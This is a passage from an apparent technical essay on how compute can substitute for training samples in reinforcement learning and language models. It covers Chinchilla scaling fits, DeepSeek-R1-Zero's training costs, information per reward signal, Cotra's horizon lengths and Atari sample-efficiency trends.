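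Adding more updates eventually stops helping. The system may fit its small store of experience too closely and do badly in new situations. It also learns partly from its own predictions of later rewards, so errors can reinforce themselves. For years, many researchers thought these methods were too erratic for anyone to predict the results of large experiments from small ones.

In 2025, Rybkin and colleagues challenged that view in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*. They tested three learning algorithms on three collections of simulated control tasks, such as making a robot walk, and varied the number of updates per sample. For each level of performance, they fitted a curve of the form

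samples needed = Dmin + (k/u)^p

Here u is the number of updates per sample, Dmin is the number of samples needed with unlimited updates, and k and p are constants that depend on the task and the target. The curves from smaller experiments predicted the samples and compute needed beyond the range of the fit. The team also had to adjust other settings, because the best batch size falls as u rises.

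As an invented example, suppose that Dmin is 100,000 steps of play, k is 400,000 and p is 1:

| Updates per sample | Samples needed | Total updates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 4 | 200,000 | 800,000 |
| 8 | 150,000 | 1.2 million |
| 16 | 125,000 | 2 million |

If every update takes the same compute, moving from one update per sample to four reduces play by 60% and increases training compute by 60%. Moving from four to sixteen saves another 75,000 steps of play but multiplies training compute by 2.5. When p is 1, the tradeoff between samples and updates follows the same curve as the one for batch size, with total updates in place of training steps. At four updates per sample, the number of samples and the number of updates are each twice their minimum.

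Designers can also spend the compute on a larger model. Later in 2025, Fu and colleagues varied model size, batch size and updates per sample together in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. Larger batches quickly made small models' predictions of future reward less accurate, but large models didn't have this problem. A setting that saves samples in a small model may therefore be a poor choice for a large one, and designers have to divide their compute between model size and updates instead of tuning each separately.

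Both studies used simulated tasks, where the researchers could repeat runs many times. They show that the exchange can be predictable, but a team with a physical robot would still need enough trials to fit its own curve.

### Practice inside a learned world model

Replay only reuses experience the system has already collected. A system with a world model, a network that predicts what the environment will do next, can also practise situations that never occurred. Researchers usually leave this imagined practice out of the sample count, but it still uses compute.

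Dreamer 4, which Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap presented in 2025, is an extreme example of this exchange. Its task was to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* by gathering materials and building a series of tools. This can take a player who sees only the screen image more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

The developers first trained a world model on the 2,500 hours of contractors' play to predict the next images from the previous ones and the player's actions. The system also learned to imitate the contractors and to predict rewards from events marked in the recordings, such as collecting an item. It then improved through reinforcement learning inside the world model.

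Dreamer 4 was the first system to obtain diamonds from recorded data alone. It did better than an earlier OpenAI system that used about 100 times as much data. But it found diamonds in only about 0.7% of test games, so the result suggests that the approach can work, but not that the system had mastered the task.

Video of people playing is easy to find, but it rarely includes a record of which keys they pressed. In a further test, the developers gave the world model all 2,500 hours of video but the matching actions for only 100 of them. It still gained most of the fully labelled version's ability to predict the effects of actions. A robotics company might therefore be able to replace much of the more expensive data from its own machines with a large collection of ordinary video.

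Dreamer 4 replaced live play with both compute and recorded human play, so its result doesn't show how much compute alone would replace an hour of experience. The earlier OpenAI system also differed from Dreamer 4 in too many ways for a simple ratio between the two to measure the trade-off between compute and experience.

Using extra compute to reduce the amount of real practice makes little sense when that practice is easy to run. A program can check the answer to a mathematics problem or run a piece of code with little compute, and its result is exact. A developer training a language model on such tasks usually has no reason to use compute to train another model to imitate the checker.

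### Larger models in place of more text

Developers of language models can save text by making the model larger. The usual starting point for working out how much is *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), in which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They summarised the results in a formula for the final loss, named after Chinchilla, a model they built to test their conclusions:

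L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. E here is a loss, not a number of samples. Even a perfect model would have this loss, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and the third is the extra loss from limited training text.

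For a fixed amount of compute, N × D is fixed, so a model with 1% more parameters must train on about 1% fewer tokens. This lowers the second term by about α% and raises the third by about β%. At the best balance, the two changes cancel:

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

The second term is therefore β/α times the third, and together they equal the third term multiplied by (1 + β/α).

Now suppose the model becomes infinitely large. The second term disappears, so the third can grow to (1 + β/α) times its former size without changing the total loss. Since this term is B/D^β, the amount of text can shrink by a factor of

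(1 + β/α)^(1/β)

With the original exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the result is about 8.5. The formula therefore implies that even an infinitely large model would need about 12% of the text that a compute-optimal model needs to reach the same loss. Dwarkesh Patel rounds the factor to ten and uses it in an argument about human learning; a later section discusses that argument.

The original exponents contain a known error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the positions and colours of points on a published chart, refitted the formula and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The original constants implied a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods gave about 20, the ratio they used for Chinchilla. The new fit also gives about 20. Its exponents,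 α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658, lower the limit to about 7.1.

The new fit also gives the trade-off for models of finite size. For the first section's invented run, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens, it predicts a loss of 2.53. The next table lists other ways to reach the same loss.

| Parameters | Tokens needed | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2e20 FLOP |
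| 2 billion | 11.7 billion | 1.4e20 FLOP |
| 10 billion | 6.0 billion | 3.6e20 FLOP |
| 100 billion | 4.0 billion | 2.4e21 FLOP |
| 1 trillion | 3.4 billion | 2.0e22 FLOP |
| no limit | 3.0 billion | no limit |

Doubling the parameters reduces the text needed by over 40% for only 17% more compute, a better trade than the one assumed in the first section, where the larger model was given 14 billion tokens. Going from 100 billion parameters to 1 trillion saves only another 15% of the text and takes more than eight times as much compute. The last row is lower than the first by a factor of 6.7 instead of 7.1 because the hypothetical run is slightly away from the best balance.

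Two DeepMind models give a real example of the exchange in the other direction. Gopher had 280 billion parameters. The later Chinchilla had 70 billion and trained on about four times as much text, with the same compute. It answered 67.6% of questions correctly on MMLU, a broad academic exam, compared with 60.0% for Gopher. Chinchilla's training made better use of the same compute, but a comparison based only on the amount of text would suggest that it simply needed far more data.

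### How far to trust the limit

The limit is sensitive to the fitted exponents because β appears both in the exponent 1/β and inside the brackets. Other teams have fitted the same formula to their own runs. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), by Muennighoff and colleagues, used results from a common collection of web text and set the two exponents equal. Bergsma and colleagues fitted the formula separately in their work on batch sizes, as did Schaipp.

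Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the formula itself. The Chinchilla formula adds the effects of model size and text, so the benefit of extra parameters doesn't depend on how much text the model sees. Videau and colleagues estimated the slopes of the loss from a large public set of training runs and found that it does. Increasing both together lowered the loss by more than the separate effects would predict. They therefore raised the sum of the two terms to a power:

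L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

The derivation of the limit still works for this version, because both the best balance and the comparison at equal loss depend only on the sum inside the brackets. The exponents change, however, and the limit changes with them. Videau and colleagues fitted both formulas to the public runs and to a new set of their own, so they appear four times in the table:

| Fit | α | β | Limit on data savings |
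|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 8.5 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Bergsma and colleagues | 0.313 | 0.282 | 9.8 times |
| Schaipp, Chinchilla formula | 0.166 | 0.336 | 27 times |
| Videau and colleagues, public runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.27 | 0.24 | 14 times |
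| Videau and colleagues, public runs, new formula | 0.32 | 0.39 | 7.7 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, Chinchilla formula | 0.34 | 0.31 | 8.1 times |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs, new formula | 0.73 | 0.63 | 2.7 times |

Most of the values are between 7 and 14, but they range from under 3 to 27. Changing the formula alone cuts the limit by a factor of three on the new runs by Videau and colleagues. Their formula also predicted the loss of larger runs more accurately than the Chinchilla formula did, which is a reason to take the lower figure seriously. "About ten" is a reasonable summary of the older fits, but it shouldn't be treated as a fixed value.

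All these values extrapolate far beyond the experiments. Developers have good evidence about models near the best balance of parameters and tokens. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) notes that α and β usually come out nearly equal, which keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters almost constant as compute grows. The limit, however, concerns huge models that see very little text. In the data that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed, five such runs, with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter, had far higher losses than the formula predicted, and the team left them out of its main fit. The 100-billion-parameter model in the table above would have 0.04 tokens per parameter.

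The formula can also be inaccurate when it is extrapolated to more compute. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted it to lower-compute runs from the original experiments and used it to predict higher-compute ones. The predictions became worse as the gap in compute widened, up to a factor of 50.

The limit of about seven or eight was derived for a compute-optimal model, so it doesn't apply to every language model in use. Developers often train small models on much more text than is compute-optimal, because small models take less compute to run. Kim and colleagues mention ratios of up to 2,000 tokens per parameter. For a model with 1 billion parameters trained on 2 trillion tokens, the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues implies that an infinitely large model could match it with about 12 billion tokens, or 160 times fewer. Most of the small model's remaining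 loss comes from its size, so extra parameters can replace a great deal of text.

Finally, the derivation assumes that each token appears once and that nothing about the training method changes except the model's size. Experiments with scarce text relax both assumptions.

### Repeated text and other uses of compute

The most obvious use of extra compute is to read the same text again. Besides their finding about four epochs, Muennighoff and colleagues gave a formula for the declining value of repetition, in which each further pass adds less than the one before:

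effective tokens = U × [1 + R × (1 − e^(−r/R))]

U is the number of unique tokens, r is the number of repetitions after the first pass, and R is a constant of about 15. Training for four epochs is then as useful as one pass over about 3.7 times as much unique text. For sixteen epochs the multiple is about 10.6, and even with endless repetition it would reach only about 16.

Kim and colleagues found that repeating data can give worse results than that formula predicts. When they trained models with 300 million parameters on 200 million tokens, the loss on new text eventually rose as they added epochs. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen this too, and excluded most such runs when fitting their formula. Under the standard training method, a model with 1.4 billion parameters also did worse than one with 600 million, although the Chinchilla formula predicts that more parameters always help.

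The stronger penalty on large parameter values, described in the first section, solved this. The best penalty was up to 30 times the usual one, and with it the loss fell steadily as the models grew. It also fell much faster than the Chinchilla formula would suggest, with an exponent of about 1 for model size instead of 0.34. The fitted curve levels off at a loss of 3.43 for an infinitely large model. The model with 1.4 billion parameters was within about 0.04 of that, so making a single model larger would have lowered the loss very little.

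Three separately trained models with 300 million parameters each, averaged together, had a lower loss than the 3.43 estimated for one infinitely large model. This may be because each model picks up different patterns in the same text. Using compute to train and combine several models can therefore save more text than the limit for a single model suggests.

The team's estimate of a 5.17-fold saving is relative to a standard method that could already repeat the text and use larger models. It can't be compared directly with the 7.1 or 8.5 from the derivation, which compares two single passes through the text. The same applies to the 12.9-fold saving in the *q0* experiment, which used saved versions of a model and many more epochs. But that result comes from completed runs, and it supports the view that the available savings depend on the training method as well as the model's size.

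Some of the extra compute is needed only during training. Kim and colleagues used a group of eight models to teach a single 300-million-parameter model, which kept 83% of the group's improvement. The finished model took no more compute to run than an ordinary model of its size. Someone who knew only its size and sample count couldn't tell that eight other models had been used to train it.

They also tested their methods on models already trained on general text, which they then trained on mathematical text. A group of models trained repeatedly on the same 4 billion tokens did better than a single model trained on 73 billion with the usual settings. This reduction in data is larger than in their main experiment, but the models had already learned a great deal from their earlier training, so we can't infer how much text a model starting from scratch would need.

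*Rethinking Pre-pretraining* treats stronger penalties, groups of models and early training on artificial patterns as competing ways to use compute when there is no more text. To compare them fairly, it gives each method the same compute and searches separately for each one's best model size. Without the separate searches, a method could appear better only because the chosen size suited it.

### Stating the compute with the sample count

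A sample-efficiency figure should always be reported with the training compute. Suppose a developer's new method reaches a loss of 2.53 with 6 billion tokens instead of 20 billion. If the new run used 1.2e20 FLOP, as the old one did, the method is a real improvement. If it used 3.6e20 FLOP, the fit by Besiroglu and colleagues predicts the same saving from just using a model with 10 billion parameters, so the developer may have discovered nothing new. To check, the developer can give the old method the same compute, tune it equally well, and count how many samples it needs.

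## When one sample is a whole task

Language models that learn by predicting text are fairly easy to compare, because every token they read produces an error score. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, a language model practising mathematics may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before a program checks its final answer and marks it right or wrong. The whole attempt, called a rollout, gets one score.

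Each rollout counts as one sample, whether it is 100 tokens long or 50,000. Developers may also count questions or tokens. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 questions 16 times each and writes 5,000 tokens per attempt. The same training then has 1,000 samples if counted by question, 16,000 by rollout or 80 million by token.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by the company DeepSeek, describes a method for training a model on right-or-wrong scores. The model writes 16 answers to each question, and each answer scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The method subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer gets about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes every token in the right answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones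 less likely. Because the score doesn't show which step was mistaken, the good steps in a wrong answer become less likely along with the bad ones.

### How much a verdict can reveal

Information theory limits how much a model can learn from a verdict. The unit is the bit, the amount of information in the result of a fair coin toss. If the model succeeds with probability p, a verdict carries on average at most

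H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) bits

A verdict provides the most information when success and failure are equally likely. If the model almost always fails, another failure adds very little. The next table also shows the chance that a group of 16 answers contains both right and wrong ones. When the answers are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average, so the verdicts don't change the model.

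| Success rate | Most information per verdict | Chance of a mixed group of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 bit | almost 100% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 81% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 15% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 1.6% |

Toby Ord compares these amounts with those in pretraining in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025). A language model picks each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, so learning the correct one gives at most about 16 bits. Once the model knows how common each token is, the figure falls to about 11 bits. For most of pretraining, the context makes the next token fairly predictable, so Ord estimates that about 3 bits remain.

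For reinforcement learning, Ord assumes rollouts of at least 10,000 tokens, since DeepSeek's first R1 model used about 12,000 on a problem from AIME, an American school mathematics competition. At one bit per rollout, 10,000 tokens give 0.0001 bits per token. Longer tasks give even less. OpenAI's o3 model succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take people 1.5 hours, and Ord guesses that it wrote about a million tokens on each. By these figures, pretraining provides between 30,000 and 3 million times as much information per token as reinforcement learning.

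The figure of 3 bits is an upper limit, because some of it is unpredictability that no model could learn to remove, such as the digits of a stranger's phone number. Ord supports the estimate by noting that GPT-4's parameters take up about 3 bits of storage per token of training text. That is weak support, because storage space doesn't show how much a model has learned, and the figures for GPT-4's size and training data are outsiders' estimates.

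Dwarkesh Patel made a related argument in 2025, with more emphasis on the success rate. For example, an untrained model might have to guess the next token from 100,000 equally likely ones. Seeing the correct token gives it 16.6 bits of information, while finding out only whether its guess was right gives it about 0.0002 bits on average, roughly 90,000 times less. This disadvantage is separate from the time and compute that long rollouts take, since the rollout here is a single token. It explains why developers pretrain a model before they use reinforcement learning, since a model that never succeeds gets no useful feedback.

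On a yes-or-no question, a verdict of right or wrong carries as much information as the full answer, because "wrong" reveals the correct answer. The full answer's advantage grows with the number of possible answers.

### What the bit count leaves out

*How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a reply to Ord and Patel, proposes that reinforcement learning succeeds despite providing so little information because its few bits are unusually useful. Most of the information in pretraining concerns details that don't affect whether the model can do a given task, such as which of two synonyms a writer chose, while a verdict concerns only success at the task. The essay points out that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps and can take a model from barely managing a task to near-perfect performance in hundreds or thousands.

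Those gains look less surprising when measured in tokens. Ten steps of 512 rollouts, with 4,000 tokens each, come to about 20 million tokens. The reply counts steps while Ord counts bits per token, so both can be right. The model may need few steps, even if each one takes a lot of computation and provides little information.

The reply's main evidence is that training a model to imitate its own successful rollouts works less well than reinforcement learning, even though imitation provides a signal at every token. The reply concludes that the difference must come from the training objective. However, reinforcement learning also uses the failed rollouts, which imitation discards, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the objective. The reply calls its explanation speculative and agrees with Patel that the method works only on a model that is already strong. Learning a language from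 scratch would take far more bits than verdicts can supply.

Developers can also give more informative scores. The number of hidden tests a program passes out of 10 has 11 possible values, so it can carry up to 3.5 bits. Ord mentions partial rewards as a possible solution but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from them. Some game-playing systems get much more. AlphaZero's search gave it a detailed training target for each position, and OpenAI Five received rewards throughout the game.

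Richer scores can also be wrong. DeepSeek found that when a second model scored answers for helpfulness, the scores kept rising while performance on programming problems fell. The company used such scores only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps in one round of training. It trained R1-Zero, its first reasoning model, using simple rules that check the answer and its format.

Ord thinks reinforcement learning succeeds because it teaches narrow skills in depth. Pretraining covers thousands of topics that the developers never considered, while reinforcement learning covers only the tasks they chose. Ord therefore expects high scores on those tasks to be a weaker sign of general ability than they used to be. Researchers could test this hypothesis by comparing gains on practised and unpractised tasks.

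In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord also uses OpenAI's published test results to estimate that developers need 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute to match the gain from letting a model use 100 times more compute when it answers. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) objects that the data behind this estimate are thin.

The shortage of bits can't fully explain such poor returns either. If every bit took 10,000 times more compute, a developer would need 10,000 times more compute to reach any given score, but each doubling of compute would still bring the same gain as before. For the gain per doubling to shrink, the compute needed per bit would have to rise during training. It does rise when rollouts get longer, as they did for DeepSeek.

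### DeepSeek-R1-Zero by each measure

DeepSeek made R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model of DeepSeek-V3, without first fine-tuning it on worked solutions. Its average score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. In each training step, the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or 512 rollouts. Over 10,400 steps, it produced about 5.3 million rollouts.

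The number of different questions is less clear. DeepSeek reports 1.6 epochs, which implies about 208,000 questions. But the mathematics, coding, science and logic questions listed in the paper add up to only 80,000, or 88,000 with a set of bug-fixing problems. Either total would mean about four epochs. The average question therefore had either 26 rollouts or more than 60.

DeepSeek doesn't say how many tokens the run generated. Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek-R1* estimates from a published chart that answers averaged about 4,000 tokens over roughly the first 8,000 steps. At that length, the whole run would have generated about 21 billion tokens. The true total is probably higher, because DeepSeek doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens after step 8,200 and the answers became much longer. If every answer had reached the maximum, the total would be about 210 billion.

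Each token took 2 operations per active parameter to generate and 6 to train on, so the run needed about 6.3e21 FLOP. This estimate leaves out the work of comparing tokens with one another, which is unusually large in DeepSeek's design, so the real figure could be a few times higher.

| Measure | Pretraining | Reinforcement learning | Second as a share of first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall-clock time | 54 days | 8 days | 15% |
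| Chip-hours | 2.66 million | 101,000 | 3.8% |
| Training compute | 3.3e24 FLOP | about 6e21 FLOP | 0.2% |
| Tokens | 14.8 trillion | about 21 billion | 0.14% |
| Information, at most | about 4.4e13 bits | 5.3 million bits | 0.00001% |

The information figures in the last row assume 3 bits per pretraining token and one bit per rollout. All the right-or-wrong verdicts together would take up less than a megabyte.

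Reinforcement learning took 15% as long as pretraining, partly because DeepSeek used 512 chips for it instead of 2,048. Reinforcement learning's share of chip-hours is about 20 times its share of compute. The compute estimate implies that the chips sustained about 2% of their peak 16-bit speed, compared with about 35% in pretraining. This is partly because the model has to generate text one token at a time during reinforcement learning, and the chips spend much of that time fetching parameters from memory. The chips may also have to wait for the longest answers to finish, and DeepSeek's system moved models in and out of chip memory between stages.

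A published percentage can mislead if its unit is unclear. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) states that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% of its pretraining compute. That figure is a ratio of chip-hours. Measured in operations, it was probably well below 1%.

Outside estimates can be much further off. Before DeepSeek published the batch size, Epoch AI assumed 65,536 rollouts per step, based on the company's earlier work. It estimated 2 trillion tokens and 6.1e23 FLOP, about a hundred times the figure above. Epoch AI said the batch size was its biggest source of uncertainty, but the alternative it gave would have changed the result by only a factor of two.

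These figures cover R1-Zero alone. DeepSeek used another 5,000 chip-hours to create examples for the final R1 model and 41,000 to train it, which brings the total to 147,000.

### Progress measured in chip-hours

Khatri and colleagues studied how performance improves as reinforcement learning continues. They used over 400,000 chip-hours in total, including 100,000 on a single run, and measured progress against chip-hours instead of samples. Every 100 steps, they tested the model on 1,000 mathematics questions that they had kept out of training, with 16 attempts at each. They then fitted an S-shaped curve to the success rate:

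R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (Cmid/C)^B)

C is the number of chip-hours so far, and R₀ is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, Cmid is the number of chip-hours at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and gets halfway between them in 5,000 chip-hours, with B equal to 1. It reaches 40% after 5,000 chip-hours, 52% after 20,000 and 57.6% after 80,000. The first fourfold increase in chip-hours adds 12 percentage points, and the second adds 5.6.

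The team combined existing techniques into a method called ScaleRL and used it to train a model with 8 billion parameters. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 chip-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000 chip-hours. Developers can therefore compare methods on shorter runs if they look at the whole curve, because some methods that were ahead early levelled off at lower performance and fell behind.

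When the team raised the limit on rollout length from about 14,000 tokens to 32,000, the model improved more slowly at first but had a higher ceiling. Larger batches had a similar effect. But changing the number of rollouts per question between 8 and 32 made almost no difference as long as the total number of rollouts stayed the same. So, at least at these batch sizes, a count of rollouts would describe the run better than a count of questions.

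The information argument also fits two of the team's other results. The ceiling rose when they left out groups in which every answer had the same score, and again when they stopped repeating questions that the model got right at least 90% of the time. A run may therefore generate many rollouts from which the model learns almost nothing.

Some gains measured in chip-hours are hard to interpret. One of the most useful changes was a schedule that let some chips keep generating rollouts while others updated the model. Khatri and colleagues attribute the gain mainly to less idle time. They count this as higher "compute efficiency", but the model hasn't necessarily learned more from each rollout or operation. In another test, more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 52% to 61%, which neither sample counts nor chip-hours would have predicted.

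ScaleRL's longest run and R1-Zero both used about 100,000 chip-hours, but they were very different in size. ScaleRL used newer chips and a much smaller model. Its run took 7,400 steps, apparently with 2,048 rollouts in each, or about 15 million in total. (The paper once describes this batch as 2,048 questions, but elsewhere it says its largest batches were 2.5 times the usual 768 rollouts, which fits 2,048 rollouts better.) The run had about 52,000 questions, so each got an average of 290 rollouts. Dwarkesh Patel says hundreds to thousands of rollouts per task are typical of this kind of training, which fits ScaleRL but not R1-Zero.

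The ceiling is the least certain part of these results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the levelling-off usually appears only late in training, beyond the budget of most projects. Several teams have instead fitted a formula with no ceiling, in which every doubling of compute brings the same gain. Both formulas fitted the paper's own runs very well. Their predictions were reliable up to twice the compute in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues also mostly tested their predictions at twice the chip-hours, so their results support short extrapolations better than they support a permanent limit.

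### Horizon length

Long-range forecasts are even more sensitive to the size of a sample. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, estimated how much compute it would take to train a transformative AI system, meaning one with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. For the part of the forecast based on neural networks, Ajeya Cotra used the formula

training compute = samples × experience seconds per sample × FLOP per second

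The middle term is the horizon length, or how much experience the learner needs to get one useful signal about how well it did. Cotra counts this experience in "subjective seconds", or seconds for a model running at human speed. If nobody can judge the model until it finishes a day-long task, each sample contains 86,400 seconds of experience, and the computer has to run the model for all of them.

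Cotra's central estimate was that the model would perform about 1e16 FLOP per subjective second, based partly on estimates of the brain's computing power, and have about 3e14 parameters. The number of samples depends on the number of parameters, through the expression K × P^α, where P is the number of parameters and K and α are constants. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose the model needs one sample per parameter:

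| Horizon length | Training compute | Total experience |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3e14 × 1 × 1e16 = 3e30 FLOP | 9.5 million years |
| 1 day | 3e14 × 86,400 × 1e16 = 2.6e35 FLOP | 820 billion years |
| 1 year | 3e14 × 3.2e7 × 1e16 = 9.5e37 FLOP | 300 trillion years |

Lengthening the horizon from one second to one day multiplies the compute by 86,400, even with the same model and number of samples. Cotra's median estimates ranged from about 1e31 to 1e38 FLOP, depending on the horizon. Cotra called horizon length the biggest source of uncertainty and considered anything from one second to several years plausible. Long horizons would also make training take too long in wall-clock time, so Cotra expected developers would have to run the model thousands of times faster than human speed.

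The case for a long horizon was that a transformative system might need abilities that evolution shaped over generations lasting many years. But Cotra also argued that systems with short horizons could do a lot of useful work. For example, a developer could train a model on general text, then on transcripts of customer service calls, and finally on people's ratings of its answers. A call lasts a few minutes, but the effective horizon would probably be much shorter, because much of what the model must learn is ordinary English, which provides a training signal at nearly every word.

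### What later language models showed

Developers have since built language models in much the way Cotra described for customer service. If R1-Zero's reinforcement learning had followed the formula, with one rollout for each of its 37 billion active parameters, it would have taken about 7,000 times as many rollouts as it did. At 4,000 tokens each, those rollouts would contain about 148 trillion tokens, ten times as many as the pretraining text. The actual run needed far fewer rollouts because pretraining had already taught the model most of what it needed to know.

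This is a reason not to multiply a model's full data requirement by the length of its longest task. Cotra's formula can still hold if a developer treats most of the learning as having a horizon of one token and only the last part a horizon of thousands. But the effective horizon is then an average over many skills, and nobody can infer it from how long the finished system's tasks take.

Even for pretraining, people disagree about what counts as one sample. GPT-3 learned from about 300 billion tokens, in sequences of up to 2,048 tokens. Counting each token as a sample gives nearly two samples for each of its 175 billion parameters, while counting each full sequence gives only about 150 million samples, or one for every 1,200 parameters. Counting tokens fits the training method better, but some of the skills GPT-3 acquired involve whole passages.

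The relationship between samples and parameters is also uncertain. The discussion of *Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* considers values of α from about 0.3 to 1.6. With 3e14 parameters and K equal to 1, the number of samples then ranges from 22,000 to more than 1e23. The author still considers a value of 1 more likely than not, but argues that the multiplier for horizon length is hard to estimate. Longer horizons make the estimated direction of each update noisier, because the reward also depends on many actions that had little effect on the result. Averaging out that noise takes proportionally more samples. For a system that learns from final results alone, doubling the horizon could therefore more than double the compute.

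The accuracy of Cotra's overall forecast can't show whether its assumptions about horizon length were right, because other inputs were wrong. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* cites an analysis that found Cotra had underestimated the annual growth of effective compute, which is compute adjusted for improvements in training methods. AI could therefore arrive earlier than Cotra predicted even if the assumptions about horizon length were right.

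The main remaining disagreement is about much longer tasks. Ord quotes the software developer Steve Newman, who points out that a model training on month-long projects would get one bit of learning per month. Real projects usually provide feedback sooner. Cotra's possible signals for programming include whether the code runs, whether it passes tests and how human reviewers rate it. Training on those signals could cut the horizon from a month to minutes or hours. It is less clear whether a model trained this way would learn to manage the whole project, since a program can pass every test and still not be one that any customer wants.

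## Progress on Atari measured in frames, hours and scores

Counting samples is hard for a month-long software project but fairly easy for Atari games. Since 2015, researchers have trained systems on the same 57 games, counted their experience in frames and published the scores. Between 2015 and 2020, the number of frames per game used in the largest projects grew 450-fold, from 200 million to 90 billion, but the number needed to reach a fixed score halved every 10 to 18 months.

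### How the scores work

Points in one game mean something different from points in another, so researchers convert them to a common scale:

human-normalised score = (system's points − random points) / (human points − random points)

On the human-normalized scale, random play scores 0 and the human reference scores 1. In *Breakout*, random play earns 1.7 points and the human reference is 30.5 points, so a system with 400 points has a normalized score of 13.8. In *Private Eye*, the human reference is 69,571 points, so a system with 100 points has a normalized score of about 0.001.

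Papers then combine the scores from each game into a mean, a median or an interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the results. A few games like *Breakout* can dominate the mean. The median avoids this, but it doesn't show how badly a system does in its worst games.

The human reference scores for Atari are fixed and not very high. According to *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026), the usual scores come from professional players in an early paper on DQN. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the reference player as someone who has played the game for two hours.

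### Frames used and frames needed

Dorner compares four large projects, with speed measured in frames per day relative to DQN:

| System | Date | Frames per game | Training time | Relative speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | February 2015 | 200 million | 9.5 days | 1 |
| Ape-X | March 2018 | 22.8 billion | 5 days | 217 |
| R2D2 | September 2018 | 37.5 billion | 5 days | 356 |
| MuZero | November 2019 | 20 billion | 12 hours | 1,900 |

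MuZero used 100 times as many frames as DQN but trained in one nineteenth of the time. At MuZero's speed, DQN's 200 million frames would take about seven minutes. The difference comes largely from hardware. Ape-X and R2D2 ran many copies of each game on hundreds of processor cores and trained on one graphics chip, while MuZero used tens of Google's AI chips. Twenty of those chips running for 12 hours come to 240 chip-hours, slightly more than the 228 chip-hours DQN used in 9.5 days on a single chip. So MuZero probably needed more chip-hours than DQN, and its chips were much faster.

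To find out whether systems were learning from fewer samples, Dorner fixed a score and compared how many frames different systems needed to reach it. Rerunning dozens of systems would have been laborious, so Dorner took the data from published training curves, which plot score against frames. Dorner then fitted an exponential trend to the lowest number of frames known at each paper's publication date. The fit included papers that set no record, so periods of stagnation slowed the trend.

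The target was the median score, over the 57 games, of DQN or one of three improved versions of it:

| Score to match | Time for the frames needed to halve |
|---|---|
| DQN | 11 months |
| Double DQN | 10 months |
| Dueling DQN | 15 months |
| C51 | 18 months |

The estimated rate of progress depends heavily on the target score. If a score takes 200 million frames to reach at first, three years later it takes about 21 million at the rate measured for DQN's score, but 50 million at the rate measured for C51's.

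The fall in frames needed for the same score shows that AI became more sample-efficient, even though the frames used rose 450-fold. The largest projects were trying to beat the record, so they combined the better methods with far more play. Looking only at the frames used can therefore mislead readers about sample efficiency.

### How much came from more play

Dorner also tracked the highest median score over time. It doubled about every 12 months with no limit on frames, and about every 23 months with a limit of 200 million frames per game. Dorner infers that roughly half of the progress came from using more samples and the rest from better methods and more compute.

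The limited record grew by 0.52 doublings a year and the unlimited one by a full doubling, so the ratio of the unlimited record to the limited one rose 39% a year. The number of frames used in the largest projects doubled about every seven months, which is about 3.3-fold a year. If the extra frames caused the whole gap, using ten times as many frames would raise the score about 1.9-fold.

MuZero's results provide a rough check on the trend. Its median score was 7.3 after 200 million frames, and a version trained on 20 billion frames reached 20.4. The score was therefore 2.8 times as high with a hundred times as many frames, while the trend would predict 3.6 times. The estimate seems roughly right, though the two versions may have differed in other ways.

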